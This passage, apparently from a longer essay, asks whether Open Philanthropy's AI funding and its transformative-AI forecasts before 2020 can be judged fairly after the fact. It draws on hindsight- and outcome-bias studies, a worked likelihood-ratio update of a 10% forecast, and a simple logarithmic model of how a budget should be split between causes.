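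Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that Britain won gave this fact an average relevance rating of 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won and 4.3 among those who read no ending.

People can read Baidu's 2017 scaling paper in the same selective way. Its curves were smooth, but they also implied that large gains in language would need enormous amounts of data. A reader who knows about GPT-3 will tend to remember the smooth curves. If language models had stalled in 2021, the same reader might well have remembered the data requirement and called the stall predictable.

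Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. Another 94 students had to guess what students elsewhere had answered without knowing the ending. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. This second task is close to that of a critic judging what a funder's staff should have expected in 2019.

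Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. If they believed something had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Insiders who now describe what they believed about AI in 2017 could easily make this mistake, and so could funders who recall forecasts they never published.

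### How large is hindsight bias?

Most later research has found the effect, but it is usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies. On average, the estimates of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't differed by 0.39 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations.

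Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an average d of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and an effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons pooled.

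Hindsight bias of this size could easily reverse the verdict in a close case, but not where the evidence at the time was overwhelming, so a defender of Open Philanthropy cannot dismiss every criticism as hindsight. Guilbault's group also found smaller effects for real events than for trivia questions, but few of these experiments involved an outcome that participants had heard about almost daily for years.

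### Good decisions with bad results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people would judge a decision by its result even when they knew all the relevant probabilities. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose an operation that would relieve a man's heart pain and add five years to his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

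Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias.

The original study had only 20 participants, so the size of the effect was uncertain. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The effect was 0.77 when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the doctor had. These effects are two to three times the usual size of hindsight bias. The gap was still 0.75 points among the 44 people who said the outcome should not count.

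People judging a decision also consider what would have happened under the rejected option. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

Open Philanthropy is in a similar position to the man who took the $200. In 2019 it decided to keep more money in reserve, and a larger AI programme was one of the options it turned down. Because AI has since advanced quickly, people will tend to rate that choice lower, even if they accept that the funder's forecast was reasonable. Outcome bias also makes people judge the funder's 2016 forecast more favourably. It looks prescient today, but it would probably look like expensive overenthusiasm if deep learning had stalled in 2018.

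### Judging a precaution after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students to judge whether someone had done enough to prevent a disaster, which neither of the earlier experiments did. The students watched a half-hour slide show about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge in winter if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage.

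The students had to apply a rule that American courts take from the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. In this case the city should hire the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

One group acted as a planning committee deciding in advance, and only 24% chose to hire the operator. A second group heard the same evidence as a trial, after the city had saved the money and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 58% found the city negligent. In a third group, the judge also warned the students about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have gone, but 56% still found the city negligent.

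The evidence suggests that the committee had the better answer. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. Even if each of those five years had brought a flood, counting the new one would make six floods in 61 years, or 9.8%, just below the threshold.

Critics of Open Philanthropy are also judging a precaution, but they have much less information than the students had. Nobody can give agreed figures for how much harm an AI catastrophe would do or how much a grant would reduce its probability. The catastrophe has also not happened. Critics know only that AI has advanced quickly, which many of them think makes a catastrophe more likely.

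### Pearl Harbor and the signals of 2015 to 2019

Fischhoff wrote in *Hindsight bias*, a later essay on his work, that the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor* had strongly influenced his first experiments. The book examined why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack in December 1941. Several government agencies each held some of the relevant information, much of which seemed to indicate that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Other warnings concerned the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and, most often, the Panama Canal, according to History News Network. Japan did attack the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, but not Siberia or Panama. Only after the attack could an investigator dismiss the warnings about Panama as noise. Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage that Fischhoff quotes, that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

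AI research between 2015 and 2019 also produced plenty of signals that pointed elsewhere. These projects looked at least as promising as language models to many people at the time, and have mattered less so far:

- In October 2016 DeepMind published the differentiable neural computer, a network with a separate memory that it could write to and read from. It learned to plan routes on a map of the London Underground.
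- In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software that let programs practise on more than 1,000 games, websites and other applications by using the screen, keyboard and mouse. OpenAI later abandoned it.
- In October 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and two colleagues published a method for training capsule networks, which were meant to recognise how the parts of an object fit together. Few systems use them today.
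- By 2018 generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, could produce convincing faces. Most leading image generators later switched to a different method.
- In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube after training in simulation. It later closed its robotics team.

OpenAI's use of compute suggests how hard it was to choose between such projects. By its own estimates, it used about 800 times as much compute on its Dota 2 system as on the first GPT model. That ratio overstates any difference in enthusiasm, because learning a game by trial and error takes a great deal of practice. Even so, a funder that read OpenAI's announcements in 2018 had little reason to think that the small language model was the more promising project. The list could also look different in ten years. Laboratories have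 already used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Dota system, to improve language models' reasoning.

Wohlstetter's argument does not excuse everyone who misses a signal. The foreword to the book warns of "a poverty of expectations", a habit of preparing for dangers that are familiar rather than likely. A funder has a good defence if it considered language models as one possibility among several, but not if it never considered them.

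### How the record looked in spring 2020

The verdict also depends on the year someone gives it. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Six months earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended less money a year for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security than it was giving to the AI policy centre at Georgetown. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre helped run an exercise about an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. A critic in April 2020 could have said that speculation about AI had distracted the funder from a danger experts had described for decades.

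GPT-3 appeared the following month, and ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026 the usual complaint was that the funder had taken AI too lightly. A crash in the value of AI companies could revive the complaint that it had taken AI too seriously. None of these events changes what the funder knew or did before January 2020.

A funder that prepares for several dangers will often face such criticism, even if it divides its money perfectly. Suppose it works on five independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking in the next decade. The chance that at least one of them strikes is

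1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%,

and whichever one does will seem to have deserved more money.

The pandemic critic did have one advantage over the AI critic, a record of past events. Influenza pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so anyone could expect another without knowing the date. Forecasters had no such record for transformative AI.

### What outcomes can fairly teach

Ignoring outcomes altogether would be a mistake. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that people are often right to revise their view of old evidence once they know what happened. He points out that a reviewer rarely has all the information the decider had. Evidence is accurate more often than it is misleading, so the outcome is a clue to what the missing information was.

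Hedden adds that even a reviewer who has all the evidence can misjudge what it supports. For example, someone analysing data on a chemical that may cause cancer might forget which of two formulas to use, where one puts an exposed person's risk at 99.9% and the other at 0.1%. If they then learn that the person got cancer, they should become much more confident in the first formula.

The same reasoning applies to the evidence about language models. Suppose a reviewer cannot decide whether the published record of 2019 made a model like GPT-3 10% or 50% likely within a year, and gives the two readings equal weight. Their average estimate is 30%. After learning that GPT-3 appeared, they should give the higher reading a weight of

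(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 83%,

which raises their average estimate to about 43%. These figures are invented, but the rise of 13 points is slightly larger than the average in Fischhoff's first experiment. A reviewer who makes an adjustment of that size is not necessarily biased.

Hedden accepts that people can adjust too far, as they seem to have done in the flood experiment. The argument also has less force when there is a written record. *Only fools avoid hindsight bias*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar case about people's memories of their own forecasts. A reader objected that the probability someone gave at an earlier date is fixed. The outcome may help someone guess that probability if nobody wrote it down, but anyone can read what Open Philanthropy published in 2016.

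But some of the information the funder had is still private, including Karnofsky's list of open research problems and many of his conversations with researchers. Baron and Hershey agree that an outcome is fair evidence about the quality of a decision when the decider had information that the judge lacks. The success of language models is therefore some reason to suspect that the private material contained stronger hints than the public record. Publishing that material would be a better way to find out than inferring its contents from the outcome.

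*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes courts' treatment of outcomes as "scattershot" and reports that judges in different areas of law disagree about whether an outcome is relevant at all.

Ignoring outcomes would also make it too easy to excuse failure, because almost anyone who has failed can say that nobody could have known. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate a danger because it has not happened yet, in which case the judgment made beforehand is the biased one. A reviewer can test the excuse by looking for people who gave sound reasons for a different view at the time, and by asking what it would have taken for the decider to find out more. Fischhoff thought it unfair to condemn people for occasional errors when information is limited, but he thought someone should then improve the system that produced the errors. A funder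 that pleads ignorance should be able to show what it has done to be better informed next time.

Some people think that outcomes affect how much blame someone deserves, even when they reveal nothing about the decision. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made famous in the 1970s. If two drivers are equally careless and a child runs in front of only one of them, most people blame that driver more. By the same reasoning, two funders with identical evidence and grants in 2019 could deserve different amounts of blame, depending on how quickly AI advanced afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether this is fair, but even a critic who thinks it is can't conclude from the outcome that the unlucky funder reasoned badly.

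### A procedure for a fair review

Reviewers should first date every source and arrange the file in chronological order. They can then read forward from 2015, writing down a probability at each stage before turning to the next document. *Hindsight bias redefined* used a similar approach to measure the bias, comparing estimates that people made at fixed points in a story with those they made after learning the ending. Its experiments do not establish that this approach cures the bias. The Nixon study is a better argument for using dated documents, because it shows how unreliable memory is. A recollection from 2025 of a conversation in 2018 belongs in the file, but it should carry both dates.

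They should also compare the funder with its contemporaries, using what those people wrote at the time. Fischhoff's students were bad at guessing what others had thought, so a reviewer's impression of informed opinion in 2019 is a poor substitute. Reviewers should choose the contemporaries by position or expertise, because choosing those people now remember will favour the ones who were right. The comparison cannot settle the case by itself, since everyone in a field may have been careless. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few other tugs carried them.

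The file should also include promising results that led nowhere, and reviewers should select results by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the ten most-cited machine-learning papers of each year or every major announcement from the leading laboratories. They could then work out how often a result that looked as promising as GPT-2 led to anything important. For each period, they should also write out the best reasons to expect a different outcome from the one that occurred.

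The evidence for this last step is mixed. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies in which hindsight bias shrank when participants had to give reasons for other outcomes, but in their own experiment, suggesting that people imagine other outcomes was not enough to reduce it. Guilbault's group found that, overall, the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might work.

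Hiding the outcome from the people judging a decision is the best-supported remedy for hindsight bias. In the flood experiment, the planning committee didn't know whether a flood would happen, and it was less than half as likely to want the precaution as the jurors, who knew that one had. Courts could in theory hide the outcome by splitting a trial so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they hear about the harm, but Kamin and Rachlinski note that jurors would probably guess that an accident had occurred.

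A review of AI funding faces a worse version of this difficulty, because every educated adult knows what happened to AI. Reviewers could disguise the file by removing names and describing the field as an unspecified technology, though many readers would still recognize it as AI. They could also rely more on forecasts recorded in advance, such as those from the 2022 tournament. The problem is easier to solve for present decisions, because a funder can give its file to an outside panel today and publish the panel's verdict in ten years.

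Hedden would object that a blind panel throws away real evidence. Reviewers can meet this objection by recording a verdict before they learn the outcome, then explaining any change they want to make once they know it. If a reviewer changes their mind because the outcome exposed a mistake in how they had read a particular paper, others can check the reasoning. The first verdict should stand if the reviewer can say only that the signs now look obvious.

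### Two outcomes that are still unknown

In late 2026, nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, and Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast still has ten years left to run. The 2019 grants may look late as well as small if AI transforms the economy by 2030, but the funder may seem to have rushed if progress stalls and the change takes until 2070.

It is also unclear whether earlier money would have helped, whereas the participants who rated the man with the $200 knew what his other choice would have paid. More funding in 2017 might have trained researchers whose work now makes AI safer, or paid for studies of systems that were soon obsolete. The grant to OpenAI shows how hard this is to judge, because OpenAI later became a leader in the race to build more powerful AI, and people still disagree about whether the funder's seat on its board did any good.

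## How far should the evidence have moved a careful funder's forecast?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. A funder that started from 10% could reasonably have reached somewhere between 14% and 18% by the end of 2019. Reaching 50% would have taken much stronger evidence than anyone had published. These estimates depend on how strongly each signal favoured an early date, which nobody can measure. The numbers given for this below are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

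### Odds and likelihood ratios

Odds compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 10% is 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, combines them:

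new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a funder in 2016 gave a 10% chance to the hypothesis that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. Suppose it also thought the chance of someone building a language model as good as GPT-2 by the end of 2019 was 30% if the hypothesis was true and 20% if it was false. The arrival of GPT-2 then has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a probability of 14%. If no such model had appeared, the ratio would have been 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875, and the funder would have had to lower its forecast to 8.9%.

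Evidence that is about equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true has a likelihood ratio near one, so it should change a forecast very little, however impressive it looks. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that people would produce plenty of weak arguments for a particular date whatever the true date was, so hearing one is almost no evidence for that date. The commenter was replying to someone who said that a person with only vague opinions could reasonably move a long way on an error-prone argument. That is fair, but it applies less to Open Philanthropy, which had already spent about a year investigating the question when it published its forecast.

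### Adding up the four signals

| Signal | Ratio on its own | Ratio after counting the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing systems after May 2016 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Growth of training compute | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Learning curves | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All four multiplied | 3.04 | 1.97 |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 25% | 18% |

The row for games leaves out AlphaGo's victories over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to avoid counting them twice. Karnofsky had already listed both among his reasons for the 10%, along with progress in image and speech recognition. The row mainly covers AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

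Compute growth gets the lowest ratio because people could read it as a reason to raise or lower the forecast, and because the largest training runs had stopped growing by 2019. The learning curves made progress look more predictable but did not show which abilities a lower loss would bring. GPT-2 gets the highest ratio because it was progress on learning from unlabelled data, one of the possible obstacles Karnofsky had named in 2016.

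Multiplying the ratios in the middle column gives

1.3 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 3.04.

The odds become 3.04 to 9, a probability of 25%. This is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether transformative AI would arrive by 2036, seeing one signal would not change how likely you thought the others were.

The four signals clearly were not independent. AlphaGo Zero was the largest run on OpenAI's compute chart, so the chart and the games are partly evidence of the same event. GPT-2 extended a pattern that Baidu had measured in 2017, and anyone who already trusted the learning curves should have been less surprised by it. A few rich companies had also begun to spend heavily on deep learning, and this was a common cause of all four signals. The companies might have done so whether transformative AI was 15 years away or 50.

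We can allow for this by asking how surprising each signal was to someone who already knew about the earlier ones. The ratios in the right-hand column are estimated this way, and they multiply to just under 2. The odds are then about 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. Reordering the rows would change the individual ratios but should not change their product.

### What would have justified 50%?

Moving from 1-to-9 odds to even odds takes a combined ratio of 9. If the other three signals kept their full ratios and were independent, GPT-2's ratio would have to be about 4.4. The funder would have to think that a model like GPT-2 was more than four times as likely to appear by 2019 if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as it was if transformative AI was coming later or never.

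That is hard to defend, because "later" includes 2040 and 2050. The AI research of 2019 would probably have looked much the same whether transformative AI was due in 2035 or 2045. Karnofsky's 50% date of about 2060 shows how much this matters. Taking 10% for the years up to 2036 leaves 40% for the years from then to 2060, and 50% for a later date or never. Now suppose the evidence had completely ruled out everything after 2060 but had not favoured 2030 over 2050. The chance of arrival by 2036 would have risen only to

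10 ÷ (10 + 40) = 20%.

Even with convincing proof that deep learning would eventually lead to transformative AI, a funder would therefore still have needed evidence about how soon it would do so.

Someone who assigned much larger ratios in 2019 would have had to believe that existing methods needed little except more scale, that enough compute would be affordable well before 2036, and that companies would pay for it. Open Philanthropy could have learned from one of its own advisers, Paul Christiano, that existing methods might be enough. He wrote in 2017 that it "now seems possible" to build general AI without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* quotes his essay. Dario Amodei's recollection of his 2017 memo on compute suggests that he held a similar view.

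In 2019 it was reasonable to take seriously the view that scale would be enough for transformative AI, but not to be nearly certain of it. Suppose a funder initially thought there was a 10% chance that this view was right. Suppose it also put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 50% if the view was right and 5.6% if it was wrong, for an overall forecast of 10%. Tripling its confidence in scale to 30% would raise the forecast to 19%, and even complete certainty would raise it only to 50%. To go higher, the funder would also have needed to know roughly how much compute was enough, and estimates based on the brain differed by a factor of billions.

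Private information, such as OpenAI's scaling results before their publication, could have justified a somewhat larger ratio, but even those results did not show which abilities would come with lower loss.

### Evidence that pointed the other way

Self-driving cars were the most visible disappointment of these years. Elon Musk predicted in 2015 that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous by 2017. The Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* reports that General Motors said in 2018 that it would launch cars without steering wheels or pedals the following year, then changed its mind. Waymo, Google's sister company, promised a driverless taxi service in Phoenix by the end of 2018. In 2019 the service covered only part of the city and took only approved passengers, with a human safety driver in every car.

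Brooks drew on this in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019) to argue that human-level general AI cannot arrive before a car that can drive itself anywhere, because a machine with that level of intelligence should be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, was now talking about 30 to 50 years for such a car, so Brooks concluded that general AI must be at least that far away.

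One reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that the early services would work only in limited areas, and that this was very different from replacing human drivers on ordinary roads. But if Urmson meant how long driverless cars would take to spread, his figure doesn't rule out someone building the first one sooner.

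The argument is also weaker for transformative AI than for human-level AI. Under Open Philanthropy's definition, a system that automated most scientific research would count as transformative even if it could not drive. A self-driving car has to avoid rare but fatal mistakes in real time, while people can check a program's research before they use it. Karnofsky had also left recent progress in self-driving cars out of his 2016 list because it did not meet his advisers' standard for what had impressed AI researchers, so there was little earlier optimism to reverse. The delays did show that a system could do well on average and still struggle for years with unusual cases. A ratio of 0.8 seems reasonable.

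Deep learning systems were also brittle. In a well-known 2014 demonstration, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, and an image-recognition network then labelled it a gibbon. The problem was still unsolved in 2019. But specialists had known about it before May 2016, so the 10% should already have reflected most of it, and a ratio of 0.95 is enough to account for its persistence.

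Learning systems also needed a lot of practice. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes training OpenAI Five for ten months on batches of about two million frames every two seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) argued that such trial-and-error learning usually could not solve the problems people wanted to use it for. Practice is cheap in a simulator. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) cites a 2019 system that could process a billion frames of one simulated environment for $25. It warns that success in such settings may not carry over to real tasks unless systems learn from fewer examples, simulators become more accurate, or skills transfer better between tasks.

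People often make this objection by pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post, replies that the teenager has already had about two decades of general training and is only being "fine-tuned on driving". This reply had some support before 2020, since GPT and BERT had learned from large amounts of ordinary text and then needed much less training for each new task. Nobody had shown the same for driving or robotics, so a ratio of 0.9 is fair.

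Together these come to

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68.

The contrary signals also overlap. A car that fails in unusual traffic and a network that misreads a slightly altered picture both do badly on inputs unlike their training data. AI Impacts' list, first published in August 2019, shows how easily someone could count one sceptic several times. It gives eight arguments based on the details of current methods, from their need for large amounts of data to their lack of common sense. All eight cite work by Gary Marcus, and six cite the same 2018 paper. AI Impacts took no position on how strong the arguments were.

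Allowing for this overlap, a combined ratio of about 0.75 seems fair. The total then becomes

2 × 0.75 = 1.5,

and the forecast rises from 10% to 14%. Treating all seven signals as independent would give 19%. In either case the contrary evidence cancels a good part of the increase, and a funder that looked only for signs of progress would have missed this.

### Starting from 3% or 25%

The 10% was a judgment, and other starting points were possible. Median answers to the 2016 survey of AI researchers ranged from 0.01% to 10% for a 20-year window, depending on the question, so someone who gave weight to all of them might have started at 3%. Someone who trusted Shane Legg of DeepMind, who gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, might have started at 25% or higher.

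*AI Timelines*, a 2021 post by Karnofsky, describes a more systematic starting point. A report for Open Philanthropy estimated the chance of transformative AI using only basic facts, such as how long people had been trying to build it without success, and how many researchers and how much computation they had used. Its central estimate was 8% by 2036.

| Starting forecast | With a ratio of 1.5 | With a ratio of 2 | With a ratio of 3.04 | Ratio needed for 50% |
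|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 32 |
| 8% | 12% | 15% | 21% | 11.5 |
| 10% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 9 |
| 25% | 33% | 40% | 50% | 3 |

A funder's final forecast depended more on the starting point than on the evidence. With the same likelihood ratio of 2, a funder who started at about 3% would have ended 2019 at 6%, and one who started at 25% would have ended at 40%. Neither would have made a mistake in updating. The funder who started at 25% could have reached 50% by treating the signals as independent. A critic who thinks a careful funder should have been near 50% by 2020 is mostly disagreeing with the 2016 forecast, which was made before AlphaGo Zero, the transformer or GPT-2 existed.

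### Karnofsky's forecasts in 2021 and 2025

In November 2021 Karnofsky still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He said he could sympathise with an estimate of 40 to 50%, but not with one below 10% or above 50% (Karnofsky, 2021, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*). Repeating the 2016 figure with less time left amounted to a slight increase. If the chance is the same every year, 10% over 20 years is equivalent to only 7.6% over 15.

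The 14 to 18% from the worked example is well within his range, so the calculation does not show that his published figure was unreasonable. It also cannot show that he had revised his view properly, since "at least 10%" would also fit with no revision at all.

By then Karnofsky had also seen GPT-3 and the 2020 scaling laws. One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by 2036. Karnofsky replied that GPT-3 had been out for more than a year and was within a factor of 1,000 of the size of a human brain, yet still did not seem to do anything much like economically useful human work. He did not think this was enough for a probability above 50%. Kokotajlo said that until about two years earlier, which would be late 2019, he had expected to wait 20 to 30 years. His reasons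 for changing his mind included AlphaStar, which appeared before the cutoff, but also GPT-3 and scaling laws.

In December 2025 Karnofsky gave a chance above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", and said that Kokotajlo had been more correct in their exchange. Moving from 10% to 50% takes a ratio of 9. Because ratios multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the change between periods. If the evidence before 2020 had a combined ratio of 2, its share is

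ln 2 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 32%.

With the contrary evidence included, the ratio is 1.5 and the share of the shift explained by evidence from before 2020 falls to 18%. If we ignore the contrary evidence and treat all the favourable signals as independent, the share is still only 51%. On these figures, between half and four-fifths of the shift depends on events after 2019.

The split depends on what Karnofsky really believed in 2016. If he privately thought the chance was 20%, he needed a ratio of only 4 to reach 50%, and a ratio of 2 would account for half of the change. But someone who puts the chance above 50% by 2031 must put it higher by 2036, so later events would have to account for more of the change. His 2025 figure may also be too high. In the same discussion, a commenter using Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI gave a median date of around 2045.

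Much of what changed after 2019 was the measured speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy assumed that effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods of using it, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual growth at 10.7-fold, using data from 2020 to 2025. Over five years, these rates compound to increases of about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, its central date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

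## Would a better forecast have justified moving money to AI faster?

A funder that raised its forecast from 10% to 18% by the end of 2019 would have had reason to give AI a larger share of its money. But in the simple model below, wrongly staying at 10% would have done only about as much damage as a 4% budget cut.

### A simple model of the budget

Suppose a funder splits a fixed budget B between AI, which gets x, and all other catastrophic risks, which get y. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending on a cause achieves the same extra amount of good. The total is then

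a ln x + b ln y, with x + y = B,

where the weights a and b express how much each cause matters. The funder does best when the last dollar achieves as much in one cause as in the other, so that a ÷ x = b ÷ y. Each cause's share of the money then equals its share of the total weight:

x ÷ B = a ÷ (a + b).

Suppose the two weights are equal when the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 10%, and AI's weight rises in proportion to that chance while the other stays fixed. A funder who treated every favourable signal as independent would put the chance at 25%. AI's weight would then be 2.5 times as large, and its share would be 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%.

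| Chance by 2036 | AI's share of the budget | Damage from staying at 50%, as an equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | None |
| 14% | 58% | 1% |
| 18% | 64% | 4% |
| 25% | 71% | 9% |
| 50% | 83% | 22% |

The last column shows how much of its budget a funder could lose and still do as well as one that kept the equal split, if it divided the rest correctly. The loss from keeping the equal split is modest because the misplaced money still does some good and the first dollars in each cause achieve the most.

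The result also depends on AI's starting share. If AI began with a fifth of the money, the same change in forecast would raise its share to 38%. The model also exaggerates the effect because it ties all of AI's weight to arrival by 2036, although AI that arrives in 2050 would matter as well. If half of AI's original weight came from later dates and did not change, a 25% forecast would bring its share to 64%.

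The same rule can set the pace of spending. Suppose a funder plans to spend its money over 20 years, and that grants made after transformative AI arrives would be useless. Each year's weight is then the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived. If the yearly risk of arrival is constant and adds up to 10% over the 20 years, the funder should spend about 5% more in the first year than if it spread the money evenly. If the risk adds up to 25%, it should spend about 15% more. A higher forecast is therefore a fairly strong reason to move money from other causes to AI, but on these assumptions it is only a weak reason to spend the reserve early.

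### Too few projects, harmful grants and the value of waiting

The model assumes that AI projects can make good use of any amount of money. If they could use only 55% of the budget well, every forecast above about 12% would lead to the same spending. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that its yearly AI governance spending depended heavily on staff time and on which opportunities staff happened to find. But money can also create projects. The Berkeley centre, for instance, expected that it could grow to several times the size the funder's grant could support.

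Logarithmic returns also imply that more spending always helps a little. Tighter regulation of AI might reduce the danger, or it might push development into countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy illustrates the effect of such doubts with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The second has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

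0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

The chance of harm halves the grant's value. If a funder found the same was true of its AI grants in general, AI's share at a 25% forecast would fall from 71% to 56%.

Waiting can be valuable too. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared planning for distant dangers to nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that it addressed the wrong problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved that problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done immediately could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

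Other work loses value with delay. It is better to correct a mistaken strategy before people have spent years on it, and people who are trained early can use their skills for longer. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, though he was least sure how much this mattered. He advised spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most specific research for later.

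That advice relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. A funder that expected it sooner would have less to gain from waiting, and new recruits would have less time to become useful, so the funder should change its mix of grants as well as its total spending.

Ord later added a reason for early research that he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its dangers by then, so each extra piece of work will count for more. Suppose the field would complete 100 units of work by an early arrival date and 1,000 by a late one. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit is worth 1/100 in the first case and 1/1,000 in the second. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, that case contributes

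(0.1 ÷ 100) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 100 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 53%

of the extra unit's expected value. At 25% it contributes 77%. A funder should therefore choose its projects largely with early arrival in mind at either forecast, even though the higher one would also justify spending more in total.

### What would better information have cost?

A funder that doubted its forecast could have paid to improve it. The costs here are rough estimates. Tracking training compute mostly means reading papers and doing arithmetic, so two or three researchers could have done it in 2018 for perhaps half a million dollars a year. Baidu's learning-curve study used about 50 years of GPU time (438,000 hours). At the time, cloud companies charged roughly $1 to $3 an hour for a suitable GPU, so repeating the whole study would have cost $400,000 to $1.3 million, plus salaries.

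A more useful version would have tested transformers. OpenAI trained the first GPT on eight GPUs for a month, or about 5,800 GPU-hours. Twenty training runs of that size would have cost at most about $350,000 in computing, and most of the models could have been much smaller. All three projects together would have cost less than a tenth of the OpenAI grant.

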